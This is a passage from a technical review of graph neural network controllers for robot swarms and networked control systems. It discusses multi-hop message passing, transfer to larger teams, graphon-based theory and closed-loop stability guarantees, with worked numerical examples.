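On a square grid, this requires $\alpha$ to be below one sixteenth. The condition also applies to the agent's own state, so it excludes robots with momentum, whose next velocity depends mainly on their present one. It also excludes Schmidt and Cui's grid epidemic, where an infected neighbour can raise the chance of infection by 25 percentage points and recovered agents stay recovered. Schmidt and Cui leave tasks that have no fixed end for future work.

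### Experiments that vary the number of hops

Tolstaya and colleagues compared flocking controllers that use zero, one, two or three exchanges of messages, and so reach one to four hops. With 100 robots and a range of 1 metre, the controller without exchanges had about ten times the cost of the others. The others did about equally well, though three exchanges had a slight lead at the highest starting speeds. In a separate comparison of different ranges, two and three exchanges were clearly better than one at 1 metre, so the benefit of the second exchange is less certain than that of the first.

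One reason for the small differences is that the robots start with random velocities, so a robot's neighbours are a fair sample of the flock, and each increase in sample size helps less than the last. If each velocity component is uniform between $-3$ and 3 m/s and the robots stand on a grid, averaging over one hop estimates the flock's mean velocity with a typical error of about 0.77 m/s. The error falls to 0.48 m/s with two hops and 0.35 m/s with three. Sampling error alone can't explain a tenfold difference in cost, though. The controller without exchanges has the same data as the simple local rule, under which the flock scattered, and it may well have failed in the same way.

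A longer radio range also gives each robot a larger sample without any relaying. This may be another reason the local rule beat every GNN at a range of 4 metres.

When a flock has a leader, a robot's neighbours are a poor guide to the velocity it should match, because only the leader's velocity matters and most robots are not close to it. Tolstaya and colleagues took controllers trained on ordinary flocks and tested them on flocks with two leaders that kept the same constant velocity. The controllers with two and three exchanges performed best. They also aligned flocks that started out flying towards their own centre, with the outer robots fastest. Velocity then depends on position, so nearby robots are again unrepresentative of the whole flock.

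Extra hops can also make a controller more sensitive to its training data. In a more realistic simulator of quadrotors, the best learned controller used three exchanges and was trained in that simulator. The same design did worse there when Tolstaya and colleagues trained it on idealised point masses. They suspect that it overfitted to the ideal dynamics.

Gama and Sojoudi also varied the order $K$ of the filter in their linear-quadratic experiments. The table gives the median cost, on the same scale as before, for GNNs with 16, 32 and 64 intermediate numbers per node and for the linear filter with 64.

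| $K$ | GNN, 16 | GNN, 32 | GNN, 64 | Linear filter, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.140 | 1.144 | 1.141 | 1.147 |
| 3 | 1.131 | 1.129 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.105 | 1.135 | 1.120 | 1.118 |

Going from two hops to four lowers the median cost of the smallest GNN from 1.140 to 1.105. This improvement is probably real, because each median comes from 100 random systems and should be accurate to roughly 0.004, even though the standard deviation between systems is 0.03 to 0.04. The GNN with 32 numbers got slightly worse between $K=3$ and $K=4$, possibly by chance.

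Even the shortest reach in the table loses little, which agrees with the theory of decaying gains. However, the networks are small. On a square grid, 41 agents lie within four hops of an interior agent, so a reach of 4 may cover most of a 50-node network. Messages in these networks also arrive instantly, so data from more distant agents is no older.

Adding links to the network is an alternative to looking more hops away, because it shortens the distances between nodes. Yang and Matni train the support matrix together with the controller and penalise the size of its entries, which pushes the entries for unneeded links to zero. By varying the penalty, they can trace how performance changes with the number of links.

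### Too many states in too few numbers

Even when a distant agent's state is within reach, it arrives mixed with many others in sums of a fixed size. If each state has six numbers, an agent holds 11 sums, or 66 numbers, after ten rounds. These have to represent 126 numbers from 21 agents on a line, 1,326 numbers from 221 agents on a grid, and 18,420 numbers from 3,070 agents on the tree with three neighbours per agent. GNN researchers call this compression *over-squashing*.

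Each agent's contribution also weakens with distance. If the agents on the tree average their neighbours' values in each round, a leader four hops away contributes 1/81 of the result after four rounds, and a leader ten hops away contributes 1/59,049 after ten. A tap of 81 would restore the leader at four hops to full weight, but it would also multiply everything else in the same sum by 81. Adding rounds does not help, because the leader's velocity is already in the sum and the agent cannot separate it from the rest.

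The harm from this mixing depends on the task. A flock that has to agree on its average velocity needs only an average, which sums of a fixed size can carry. The mixing distorts distant states the most, but these matter least when the optimal gains decay quickly with distance. Tasks are difficult when they depend on one particular distant agent, or on many distant agents separately.

A nonlinear layer can help if the important agents are recognisable. If a leader's state includes a number that marks it as a leader, the first layer can learn to pass on only marked velocities, so the sums contain little else. The controllers of Tolstaya and colleagues had neither such a mark nor trainable messages. The other remedy is to send longer messages, which increases traffic.

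## Does a controller trained on a small network work on a larger one?

Li and colleagues trained their controller to imitate a path-planning expert that could not handle more than 14 robots in dense surroundings, so the expert could hardly have supplied training data for a team of 60. Engineers in this position train a controller on a small network and run it on a large one. Papers often justify this by citing weight sharing, permutation equivariance and stability together, although each supports a different claim.

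Weight sharing lets a trained controller run on a network of any size. A single fully connected network for the whole team can't do this, because its first layer expects a fixed number of inputs. But the trained controller may still perform badly at a new size, as the exact-averaging taps for a line of five robots did on a line of six.

Permutation equivariance concerns different numberings of the same network. A permutation matrix can relabel a network of 50 robots but cannot turn it into a network of 51, so equivariance implies nothing about how a controller behaves on a network of a different size.

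A controller performs well at a new network size only if the agents' neighbourhoods resemble those in training and its filters' outputs change little in response to the remaining differences. Gama and colleagues attribute their controllers' success on larger flocks to equivariance and stability, but the theorems for both properties compare networks with the same number of nodes.

### How large the training network has to be

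If a large network consists of neighbourhoods that also occur in the small network used for training, a GNN without memory outputs the same action for each node as it would for a node with the same neighbourhood in the small network. Whether that action is still appropriate in the larger network depends on the task.

The averaging problem, in which each agent in a line shifts its number once, is a favourable case. The table gives the centrally optimal weights for the agent in the middle of the line:

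| Agents in the line | Own number | Each neighbour | Each agent two hops away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $-0.500$ | 0.250 | – |
| 5 | $-0.545$ | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| 9 | $-0.553$ | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| Endless | $-0.553$ | 0.171 | 0.065 |

The weights settle quickly as the line grows because distant agents matter little in this problem. With nine agents, the best rule for the middle agent is almost the same as on an infinite line. A controller trained on three agents would learn to give each neighbour nearly 50% more weight than it should in a long line.

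Path planning has a similar threshold. Gama and colleagues trained controllers on teams of 4 to 16 robots and tested each controller on 40 robots. Performance improved up to a certain training size and then levelled off. When Li and colleagues tested with 14 robots, the added travel time was 18.5% for a policy trained on 4 robots and 7.1% for one trained on 12. They suspect that robots in small teams collide too rarely for the policy to learn much, and that small teams form unusual communication graphs. The average number of robots in range fits that explanation. With a communication range of 5 cells on a 20 by 20 map, a robot in a team of 4 has at most 0.6 others in range on average, compared with 1.8 in a team of 10.

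In a small team, most robots are also near the boundary. In a 7 by 7 grid, only 9 of the 49 robots have a complete two-hop neighbourhood, while in a 70 by 70 grid 89% do. A GNN trained on the small grid therefore learns mainly from incomplete neighbourhoods, which are rare in the large one.

In other tasks, the best rule keeps changing as the network grows. The velocity part of the flocking expert's rule equals $-N(v_i - \bar{v})$, so it reacts more strongly in a larger team. With steps of 0.01 seconds, each step removes half of a small deviation from the average velocity in a team of 50, and all of it in a team of 100. Above 200 robots, it overshoots by more than the original deviation, and only the acceleration limit stops the error from growing. A GNN that copies the expert for 50 robots therefore does not copy the expert for 500, which may be an advantage given this overshoot.

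### How strongly a filter reacts to a changed graph

Neighbourhoods in a new network rarely match those in training exactly. In *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, Gama and colleagues bound how much a filter's output changes when the graph changes but the taps stay the same. The bound depends on how steep the frequency response $h(\lambda)$ is, because changing the graph shifts the eigenvalues of $S$.

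They call a filter *Lipschitz* if the curve is nowhere steeper than some constant $C$:

$$|h(\lambda_2) - h(\lambda_1)| \le C\,|\lambda_2 - \lambda_1|$$

A filter is *integral Lipschitz* if

$$|h(\lambda_2) - h(\lambda_1)| \le C\,\frac{|\lambda_2 - \lambda_1|}{|\lambda_1 + \lambda_2|/2}$$

For a smooth curve, this means $|\lambda h'(\lambda)| \le C$. The curve can be arbitrarily steep near $\lambda = 0$ but has to flatten as $\lambda$ grows.

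Suppose every link becomes 10% stronger, so that $\hat{S} = 1.1\,S$. Every eigenvalue also grows by 10%, so an eigenvalue of 0.1 becomes 0.11 and an eigenvalue of 4 becomes 4.4. With $C = 1$, a Lipschitz filter's response can change by at most 0.01 at the small eigenvalue and 0.4 at the large one. An integral Lipschitz filter's response can change by at most about 0.095 at any eigenvalue.

For general changes, first relabel the new graph so that it resembles the old one as closely as possible. An *absolute* change has the form $\hat{S} = S + E$. A *relative* change has the form $\hat{S} = S + ES + SE$, which ties the change at each link to the strength of the links around it. If $E$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$, then, up to terms of order $\varepsilon^2$,

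$$\|H(S) - H(\hat{S})\| \le C\,(1 + \delta\sqrt{N})\,\varepsilon \qquad \text{(Lipschitz filter, absolute change)}$$

$$\|H(S) - H(\hat{S})\| \le 2C\,(1 + \delta\sqrt{N})\,\varepsilon \qquad \text{(integral Lipschitz filter, relative change)}$$

The left side is the largest difference in output over all input signals of length 1. $\delta$ measures how much the eigenvectors of $E$ differ from those of $S$, and is at most 8. In the worst case, the factor $1 + \delta\sqrt{N}$ is 58 for 50 agents and 81 for 100, so the guarantee weakens as networks grow. The factor disappears if $E$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is when all links strengthen in the same proportion.

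For a GNN with $L$ layers that pass $F$ numbers per node from one layer to the next, the bound is $LF^{L-1}$ times as large, provided that no filter's response exceeds 1. With two layers and 32 numbers per node, that is another factor of 64. Gama and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and their experiments confirmed that it is.

The condition has hardly changed since. *Stabilizing Filters for Graph Signal Generation* (Schmidt and Mateos, 2026) uses it for models that generate signals on graphs, such as brain activity. The paper defines relative change with an extra factor of one half, which removes the 2 from the bound, and takes $C$ to be the smallest constant that works over a stated range of eigenvalues. The range is needed because no nonconstant polynomial meets the condition for all $\lambda$. The filter with taps 1, 0.5 and 0.25 has $C = 3$ for eigenvalues between $-2$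 and 2, as on a line. If robots crowd together until the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is 10, the constant rises to 55.

Making a filter stable limits how well it can distinguish signals with large eigenvalues. With $C = 1$, an integral Lipschitz filter's responses to signals with eigenvalues 4 and 4.4 differ by at most 0.095, while its responses to signals with eigenvalues 0.1 and 0.2 can differ by up to 0.67. With the Laplacian, the poorly separated signals are those that vary sharply between neighbours. With the adjacency matrix, they are the smoothest signals, which matter most to a flock.

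Gama and colleagues argue that GNNs avoid this trade-off because the nonlinearity moves part of a signal to smaller eigenvalues. Suppose six robots in a ring hold $(1,-1,1,-1,1,-1)$, which has eigenvalue 4 under the Laplacian. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives $(1,0,1,0,1,0)$. This is half the original signal plus a constant signal of $1/2$, which has eigenvalue 0, where a stable filter can be as selective as needed. But the tanh in their flocking controllers only shrinks the original values to $\pm 0.76$, so the signal keeps its eigenvalue of 4.

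Training doesn't automatically produce integral Lipschitz filters. Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna add a penalty on the largest value of $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$, and warn that too heavy a penalty drives all the taps to zero. In a film-recommendation test with 1,582 films, the GNN with the penalty changed its output less when the graph changed. Its prediction error was 0.83, against 0.84 for both an ordinary GNN and a linear filter, so the added stability didn't reduce accuracy in this test. The nonlinearity gave no visible gain in accuracy over the linear filter.

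The theorem doesn't cover an extra robot, because $S$ and $\hat{S}$ have the same number of rows. We could treat the sixth robot as having always been there without a link, so that its arrival only adds a link. But that link gives $E$ a norm of 1, compared with 1.73 for the matrix of the five-robot line. A bound that ignores terms of order $\varepsilon^2$ is of little use for a change that large. The same is true of any full-strength link that appears or disappears while robots move.

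### Graphs drawn from a common limit

Another body of theory does compare networks of different sizes, by treating them as samples from one source. A *graphon* is a function $W(x,y)$ that gives the probability of a link between two points $x$ and $y$ in the interval from 0 to 1. As *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains, we can sample a graph of $n$ nodes by picking $n$ random points and linking each pair with the probability $W$ assigns. Theorems in this area show that a GNN's output on one such graph is close to its output on another from the same graphon. Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro proved one in 2020, and Gama and colleagues cite it to support their claim that controllers transfer to larger teams.

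In the simplest case, $W$ is 0.5 everywhere, so a node has about 25 neighbours in a graph of 50 nodes and about 500 in a graph of 1,000. If each node adds up its neighbours' values and divides by the number of nodes $n$, it estimates 0.5 times the population average in both graphs, and more precisely in the larger one. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people can stand in for one of 10,000.

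The argument holds only if each node gains neighbours as the network grows. *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (2026) points out that the approach of Ruiz and colleagues applies only to large graphs whose number of links grows with the square of the number of nodes. A swarm that spreads out at constant density doesn't meet this condition. If each robot has six neighbours, 50 robots share 150 links and 1,000 robots share 3,000, so the proportion of linked pairs falls from 12% to 0.6%. The limiting graphon is zero everywhere, so it gives no information about what a robot computes. The condition would hold if more and more robots crowded into the same area, but they would eventually collide.

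In 2023, Le and Jegelka developed a theory for sparse graphs, including those whose number of links grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. It replaces graphons with *graphops*, operators that describe how signals spread over a very large graph. However, according to *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), their theorem compares regular discretisations of one common limiting operator. A square formation might meet this condition, but a swarm with clumps and gaps does not obviously meet it.

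Even where these assumptions hold, the theorems concern the controller's outputs, not its control cost. A controller's actions can be similar in a small and a large network but wrong in both, or right only in the small one. *On Sparse Graph Limits* therefore distinguishes size transferability, which compares one fixed model on graphs of different sizes, from size generalisation, which means learning on small graphs and predicting well on larger ones. *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks* (2025) adds that size transferability usually assumes that the training and test graphs have similar structure.

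*Zero-Shot Size Transfer for Neural ODEs on Sparse Random Graphs* (2026) tests graphon transfer by training models on graphs of 16 nodes and testing them on graphs of up to 1,024. The models learn to predict how signals on a graph evolve. This task is related to control but easier to transfer, because an error does not change the system being predicted. On dense graphs, the errors were no worse at the larger sizes. On thinned graphs, they depended on the graphon and came closer to the dense results as the graphs grew. For three of the four graphons, thinning keeps a share $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the links, so the number of neighbours still grows eightfold between 16 and 1,024 nodes, whereas in a swarm of constant density it would not grow.

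### Tests on larger teams

*Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) cites work that traces failures at new sizes to changes in the distribution of neighbourhoods. The most direct such change is in density. If twice as many robots share the same area, each has about twice as many neighbours. Without normalisation, the sums from the third round of messages are about eight times as large, which may be far outside the training range. A test on a larger team is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how its density compares with the density in training.

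| Study | Trained on | Run on | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking, Gama and colleagues | 50 robots | up to 100 | not stated | recurrent GNN almost unchanged, GNN nearly as good |
| Path planning, Li and colleagues | 10 robots, 20×20 map | 60 robots, 50×50 map | held fixed | no visible loss |
| Path planning, Gama and colleagues | 10 robots, 20×20 map | 20 to 100 robots, 50×50 map | varies | more cases fail as the team grows |
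| Linear-quadratic, Gama and Sojoudi | 50 nodes | up to 100 | links to the five nearest nodes | GNN and linear filter adapt, separate networks do worse |

The flocking result covers only teams up to twice the training size. Gama and colleagues give a minimum starting distance between robots, but don't state whether the starting area grew with the team. If the area stayed the same, each robot in the largest team had about twice as many neighbours as in training, and the result is stronger than the doubling in team size alone suggests.

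The path-planning test of Li and colleagues is the cleanest of the four because they scaled the map to keep the share of cells filled by robots and obstacles at about 12%. Even their weakest version brought at least 54 of the 60 robots to their goals in 995 of 1,000 cases.

In the other path-planning test, robot density ranged from a third of the training value to 1.6 times that value. The share of failed cases rose considerably, though fewer than 3% of the robots failed even in teams of 100. Part of the rise comes from the measure, which counts a case as failed if any robot misses its goal. About 9% of cases failed in teams of 10, the training size. If robots failed independently at the same individual rate in larger teams, 31% of cases would fail with 40 robots and 61% with 100. Failures are not independent, because robots block each other, but the calculation shows why the share of robots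 that arrive is a fairer measure across team sizes.

Gama and Sojoudi kept the number of links per node roughly constant and normalised the support matrix, so each node's surroundings in the larger networks were much like those in training. The separate networks lost their slight advantage at 50 nodes and transferred worse, probably because each new node has to copy a network trained for a different neighbourhood. GNNs trained with penalties on both the size and the steepness of their filters transferred best, as the perturbation theorem would suggest. The reported costs include only runs that stayed stable, so they don't measure how often a controller failed to keep a larger network stable.

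More recent tests include clear failures. *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* trains its planners on teams of 10 robots that must cover a set of goals. When the team grew to 50 robots, coverage fell by 23.5% and 24.5% for two versions of its attention-based planner and by 34.5% for a plain graph convolution. The paper attributes the drops to the small training team. Attention may have helped because its weights add up to 1, so extra neighbours do not inflate the messages.

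*Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) shows that equivariance alone does not guarantee good performance on other team sizes. One of its baselines, SEGNN, is a GNN that is equivariant to rotations as well as relabelling. After training on four agents, it could run on other team sizes but did much worse on them. The paper's own method pools agents by role into a fixed-length summary. Its four-agent policy beat two standard methods on teams of three, five and six, even though those methods were trained separately on each size. The best results at every size came from starting with a small-team policy and continuing to train it on the larger team, which is possible only where training at the larger size is feasible.

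Transfer to a smaller network can also fail. Owerko and colleagues trained controllers to spread 32 robots over an area with 32 points of interest, then varied both numbers. Their transformer beat a classical distributed method at every density they tried, but it struggled with 8 robots. On maps of real cities, where points of interest cluster, they concluded that both the transformer and an earlier GNN controller had overfitted to the evenly spread training data. Those tests still used 32 robots, so team size did not cause this failure.

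The largest ratio of deployed size to training size comes from a controller that isn't a GNN. *Toward Scalable Multirobot Control* (2024) trains a distributed policy on three robots in a straight-line formation and runs it on 4, 200 and 1,000. The method gives the first robot two neighbours and every other robot three, counted as in training, and copies the second robot's three learned weights to every later robot. The formation stayed stable at every size. Keeping the neighbourhoods alike was enough here, but holding a formation is a much more local task than agreeing on a velocity.

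In most of these tests, a larger team also has a different communication graph, so either change could cause a drop in performance. *One Future, Every Robot* tests the two changes separately for its predictor of a swarm's state. It trains the predictor on swarms of 10 and 18 robots with at most four neighbours each. One set of runs then changes the graph, for example to a ring, and another keeps the type of graph used in training but increases the swarm to 36, 72 or 108 robots. Testing a controller this way would show whether training on more robots or on more varied graphs is the better remedy.

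## Does a local controller keep the whole system stable?

When a robot moves, its neighbours sense the change and respond, and at the next step the robot responds to them. Each pass through this feedback loop can shrink or enlarge a disturbance, and restricting each robot to local information does not determine which. *Closed-loop stability*, meaning that the system stays bounded or returns to rest under the controller, therefore needs a separate argument.

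A small example shows how a harmless local rule can fail. Robots in a line each hold a position $x_i$, and at every step each robot moves towards its neighbours:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) - 0.6\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}\big(x_i(t) - x_j(t)\big)$$

This is a graph filter of order 1 on the Laplacian, with taps 0 and $-0.6$. If only one robot moved, it would close 60% of the gap to a single neighbour, or overshoot the midpoint of two neighbours by only a fifth of its starting distance from that point. The table gives the factor by which each step multiplies the most persistent pattern of disagreement when all the robots move at the same time.

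| Robots in the line | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor per step | $-0.2$ | $-0.8$ | $-1.05$ | $-1.17$ | $-1.4$ |

Two or three robots reach agreement. With four, a zigzag in the positions changes sign at every step and grows by 5% per step, and with five it grows by 17%. A tanh on the actions would cap the growth, but the robots would keep oscillating. Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, make the general point that a guarantee for each local controller is not enough, because the interconnection has to preserve that guarantee.

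The example also shows that a filter can be stable in one sense and not in another. The perturbation theorem of the previous section concerns how much a GNN's output changes when the graph changes and the input does not. This filter does well by that standard, since its frequency response $-0.6\lambda$ is nowhere steeper than 0.6. Closed-loop stability concerns what happens when each output helps to determine the next input, and this filter is unstable in that sense with four robots.

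Training alone does not guarantee that the whole system is stable, because it minimises the cost over a limited number of steps. A disturbance that grows by 1% per step is only 64% larger after 50 steps, which may barely affect the cost. Furieri, Galimberti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distributed neural network control with dependability guarantees* that the cost over the training horizon can be low while the cost over all time is infinite.

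### A limit on how hard the controller may push

For linear systems, Gama and Sojoudi derived a condition on the trained filters that rules this out. Take one number per node and add a disturbance $e(t)$ to the actions:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B\big(\Phi(x(t)) + e(t)\big)$$

Here, the loop counts as stable if the total size of the states over all time is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total size of the disturbances.

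The derivation starts with a bound on the GNN's output. The filter in layer $\ell$ can enlarge a signal at most by its size $C_\ell$, the greatest height of its frequency response. (With several numbers per node, $C_\ell$ adds up the heights of all the curves that start from one input number and takes the largest such sum.) Functions such as tanh and ReLU never enlarge a number. The whole GNN therefore satisfies

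$$\|\Phi(x)\| \le C\,\|x\|, \qquad C = C_1C_2\cdots C_L$$

Let $\|A\|$ be the largest factor by which the matrix $A$ can stretch a vector. Putting the bound into the dynamics gives

$$\|x(t+1)\| \le \xi\,\|x(t)\| + \|B\|\,\|e(t)\|, \qquad \xi = \|A\| + C\,\|B\|$$

If $\xi < 1$, every state is smaller than the one before it, apart from what the disturbances add. Applying the inequality repeatedly and summing the geometric series yields

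$$\sum_{t}\|x(t)\| \le \frac{1}{1-\xi}\Big(\|x(0)\| + \|B\|\sum_t \|e(t)\|\Big)$$

so the loop is stable. Control engineers call this a small-gain condition, because it limits how much a signal can grow on its way round the loop.

The condition is very strict because it requires $\|A\| < 1$, so the system must already be stable without the GNN. Even some stable systems fail it. The matrix with rows $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ eventually brings every state to zero, but it first stretches some states by a factor of 2.1. Gama and Sojoudi use $\|A\| = 0.995$ and $\|B\| = 1$ in their experiments, so the condition holds only if $C < 0.005$. This would limit the GNN's action to less than half a percent of the size of the state.

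Good control needs much larger actions than this limit allows. For a single node with $x(t+1) = 0.995\,x(t) + u(t)$ and the cost $x^2 + u^2$, the optimal action is $u = -0.61x$, which is more than 100 times the limit and takes the state to $0.38x$ in one step. The condition fails because it adds magnitudes and ignores signs, so it doesn't distinguish an action that pushes the state towards zero from one that pushes it away. Here it uses $0.995 + 0.61 = 1.61$, but the true factor is $0.995 - 0.61$.

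So a controller can violate the condition and still work. Gama and Sojoudi also tested a system with $\|A\| = 1.01$, for which no value of $C$ meets the condition. The state grew without control but went to zero with the GNN. As they raised $\|A\|$ from 0.95 to 1.01, the cost rose steeply without control but only slightly with the GNN. However, the instability was mild, since the state could grow by at most 1% per step without control.

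The system also suited the controller because $A$ and $B$ had the same eigenvectors as the support matrix. Without the tanh, the component of the state along each eigenvector then evolves independently, and the filter can correct it without disturbing the others. An earlier paper, Gama and Sojoudi (2020), *Graph Neural Networks for Distributed Linear-Quadratic Control*, showed the importance of this match in tests on networks of 20 nodes. With matching eigenvectors, the learned controllers worked well even as $\|A\|$ approached 1. With a random $A$ unrelated to the graph, all the distributed controllers failed once $\|A\|$ exceeded 0.8, although a system with $\|A\|$ below 1 is stable without any control.

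For unstable systems, Gama and Sojoudi suggest first designing a stabilising controller, which is often possible in power networks, and then training a GNN on top of it to lower the control cost.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Engineers seldom know $A$ and $B$ exactly. Gama and Sojoudi trained controllers on one system and ran them on another, made by adding random noise to the matrices, including the support matrix. The error $\varepsilon$ bounds the change in each matrix. In theory, the constant $\xi$ changes by at most $(1+C)\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the size of the filters, so smaller filters should make the loop less sensitive to these changes. They therefore compared ordinary training with training that penalized the filters' size, the steepness of their frequency responses, or both.

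| Penalty in training | Share of trajectories that stayed stable |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Size | 100% for errors below 0.05, 99.5% at 0.056, 90% at 0.1 |
| Steepness | about 92% at 0.01, about 80% at 0.1 |
| Both | 100% at 0.01, then a rapid fall |

The size penalty helped most, as the theory predicts, but it succeeded well beyond what the theory guarantees. With $\|A\| = 0.995$, an error of 0.05 can raise the norm to 1.045, and then no GNN can satisfy the condition. The plain GNN's 55% matters more for practice because it came from a controller that worked well on the system it was trained on. A good result on the nominal model is therefore weak evidence of stability on the real one.

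Sharing weights seems to have helped as well. On the altered systems, the control cost rose by about 7.5 times its nominal value with separate networks at each node and by about 1,400 times with a central neural network, probably because they lost control of some trajectories. With the GNN that had the size penalty, it rose by 25% at every error tested.

### Letting the controller see only the disturbances

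Small filters secure stability by making the controller weak. A different approach is to remove the loop, which allows a strong controller. Suppose the system is already stable, perhaps because each agent has a simple stabilising controller, and let the neural network only add to its actions. The system evolves as

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, u_{t-1}) + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a disturbance from outside and $w_0$ is the starting state. An agent with an exact model of $f$ can compute $w_t$ by subtracting the model's prediction from what it measures. Nothing the controller does affects this difference, so a network that sees only disturbances has no loop through which its own actions could come back.

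The system $x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + u_{t-1} + w_t$ starts at $x_0 = w_0 = 8$ and has no later disturbances. Under the badly chosen rule $u = -2x$, the state goes to $-12$, then 18, then $-27$, and keeps growing in size without limit. Applying the same gain to the disturbance, $u = -2w$, gives $-12$, then $-6$, then $-3$. This rule overshoots at the first step, but the control is zero after that, so the state halves at each step.

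In principle this restriction costs nothing. Any controller that keeps the system stable produces the same behaviour as some stable rule that maps disturbances to actions. But a network trained in practice covers only part of that space, and it often helps to react to the state directly. Cao and Furieri, in work from December 2025, therefore split each action into a size and a direction:

$$u_t = |\mathcal{M}_t(w_0, \dots, w_t)| \cdot D_t, \qquad |D_t| \le 1$$

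The magnitude $\mathcal{M}_t$ comes from a GNN that takes the disturbances as input, followed by a recurrent unit with fading memory at each node. The direction $D_t$ comes from a second GNN with its own recurrent unit. This second GNN takes the states as input, so it can respond to the other agents' positions. Its output sets the mean and spread of a probability distribution, and a tanh keeps the sampled direction between $-1$ and $1$.

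The stability proof works by tracking the signal through the controller. A sequence is *summable* if, for a chosen $p$, the $p$-th powers of the sizes of its terms have a finite sum, which means the sequence must go to zero.

1. The disturbances are summable, by assumption.
2. The first GNN has a finite gain, which means that its output is at most some fixed multiple of its input in total size. Its output is therefore summable.
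3. The recurrent unit also has a finite gain, because all its eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle. The magnitudes are therefore summable.
4. No action is larger than its magnitude, since $|D_t| \le 1$. The actions are therefore summable, whatever the second GNN does.
5. The system was stable to begin with, so summable actions and disturbances produce summable states.

The gains must be finite but need not be small. The argument therefore holds for any weights, as long as the recurrent unit keeps its eigenvalues in range, so the controller is safe to run before and during training.

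A stable controller can still perform badly. In the scalar example, suppose the magnitudes are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and the direction is always $+1$, which pushes the state away from rest. The state goes from 8 to 20, then to 18, 13, 8.5 and 5.25. It eventually returns to rest, but only after reaching two and a half times its initial distance.

### What the proof takes for granted

The system has to be stable before the network is added. Cao and Furieri consider this a mild requirement because simple local controllers are often enough to stabilise the system. In their experiments, each agent has a proportional controller that pulls it towards its goal. The method cannot be applied to a system that nobody can yet stabilise with local information.

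The disturbances also have to die out. A single push meets this condition, but steady wind on a drone or constantly fluctuating demand in a power grid does not, because the total disturbance keeps growing.

The exact model is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If the model is wrong, the computed disturbance contains an error that depends on the states, and the loop is back. Suppose the true factor in the scalar example is 0.6 while the model has 0.5. The agent then takes a tenth of its previous state for a disturbance. With the rule $u = -kw$, the state evolves as

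$$x_t = 0.6\,x_{t-1} - 0.1k\,x_{t-2}$$

which is unstable as soon as $k$ exceeds 10, although with an exact model every $k$ is stable.

Saccani and colleagues, who use the same reconstruction of disturbances, call the guarantee strictly nominal and supply a condition for inexact models. Let $\gamma_\Delta$ be the gain of the model error, $\gamma_F$ that of the stabilised system and $\gamma_R$ that of the neural controller. The loop is stable if

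$$\gamma_\Delta\,(\gamma_F + 1)\,\gamma_R < 1$$

In the example $\gamma_\Delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma_F = 2.5$, so the condition allows $k$ up to 2.9. This is again a small-gain condition, but it is much less restrictive than that of Gama and Sojoudi. It multiplies the controller's gain by the size of the model error, so the controller may have a high gain where the model is accurate.

### Rewards and a loose bound

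Cao and Furieri trained their controller on the same five-agent task as in their comparison of critics, and then ran it on larger teams. For comparison they trained a GNN without the stability guarantee. They report the total reward of the team, which naturally grows with the number of agents. Dividing by that number gives:

| Reward per agent | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
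| With the guarantee | 54.8 | 53.0 | 50.3 |
| Without it | 40.7 | 38.2 | 35.2 |

As the team grows from five to ten agents, reward per agent falls by 8% for the controller with the guarantee and by 14% for the one without it. But the version without the guarantee also lacks the proportional controller that pulls agents to their goals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from that controller and how much from the bound on the actions.

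The agents' behaviour over time is better evidence about stability. With untrained weights, the guaranteed controller brought teams of one to ten agents to rest, while the plain GNN did not. After training, agents under the guaranteed controller settled, but those under the plain GNN kept oscillating near their goals.

Cao and Furieri also bound how far a trajectory moves when the communication links or the weights change. They concede that the bound includes a term that stays positive when nothing changes, and attribute it to the random directions, which make two runs of the same controller differ. The proof allows the two directions to be opposite at every step, a difference of up to twice the magnitude. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that a small change in the links could alter the path considerably. Such a change can't make the system unstable, because the stability proof applies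 to the changed controller too.

That protection covers changes in the communication links. If a new physical unit joins, the dynamics change, and stability has to be proved again, starting with a stabilised system and a correct model.

### Units that come and go

Saccani and colleagues deal with this situation in a small direct-current power grid. They start from existing local controllers that keep the grid stable whenever an approved unit joins or leaves, and add a neural layer to improve the voltage. Each unit has its own network instead of a shared GNN, so the units can differ.

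Saccani and colleagues let each unit's network pass its output to the neighbours' networks at every step, which creates a second feedback loop that their design has to control. Cao and Furieri's controller avoids this loop because each agent keeps its memory to itself. If each network passed on 40% of the sum it received and every unit had three neighbours, signals would grow by 20% per round among the controllers alone. The gain of each network therefore has to fall as the number of links rises. In Saccani and colleagues' grid, where a unit has up to three neighbours, each network's gain is limited to 0.289 when the whole controller is to have a gain of 1.

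A formula turns unrestricted training variables into gains that stay within the limit, so training can use ordinary gradient descent. When a unit joins, only it and the units whose links change may have to recompute their gains, and no existing network needs retraining.

In simulation, a sixth unit joined a grid of five, then the load increased, and then one unit left. Over the 0.4 seconds after each event, the neural layer reduced the peak voltage deviation by 56% to 60% compared with the local controllers alone. The loads are nonlinear and the model inside the controller is linear, so the model was never exact. With the simulated controller gain of 25, the product in the robustness condition is about 0.008, so the condition holds by a wide margin. However, Saccani and colleagues could check it only for voltages within 10 volts of their targets.

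### Energy instead of a model

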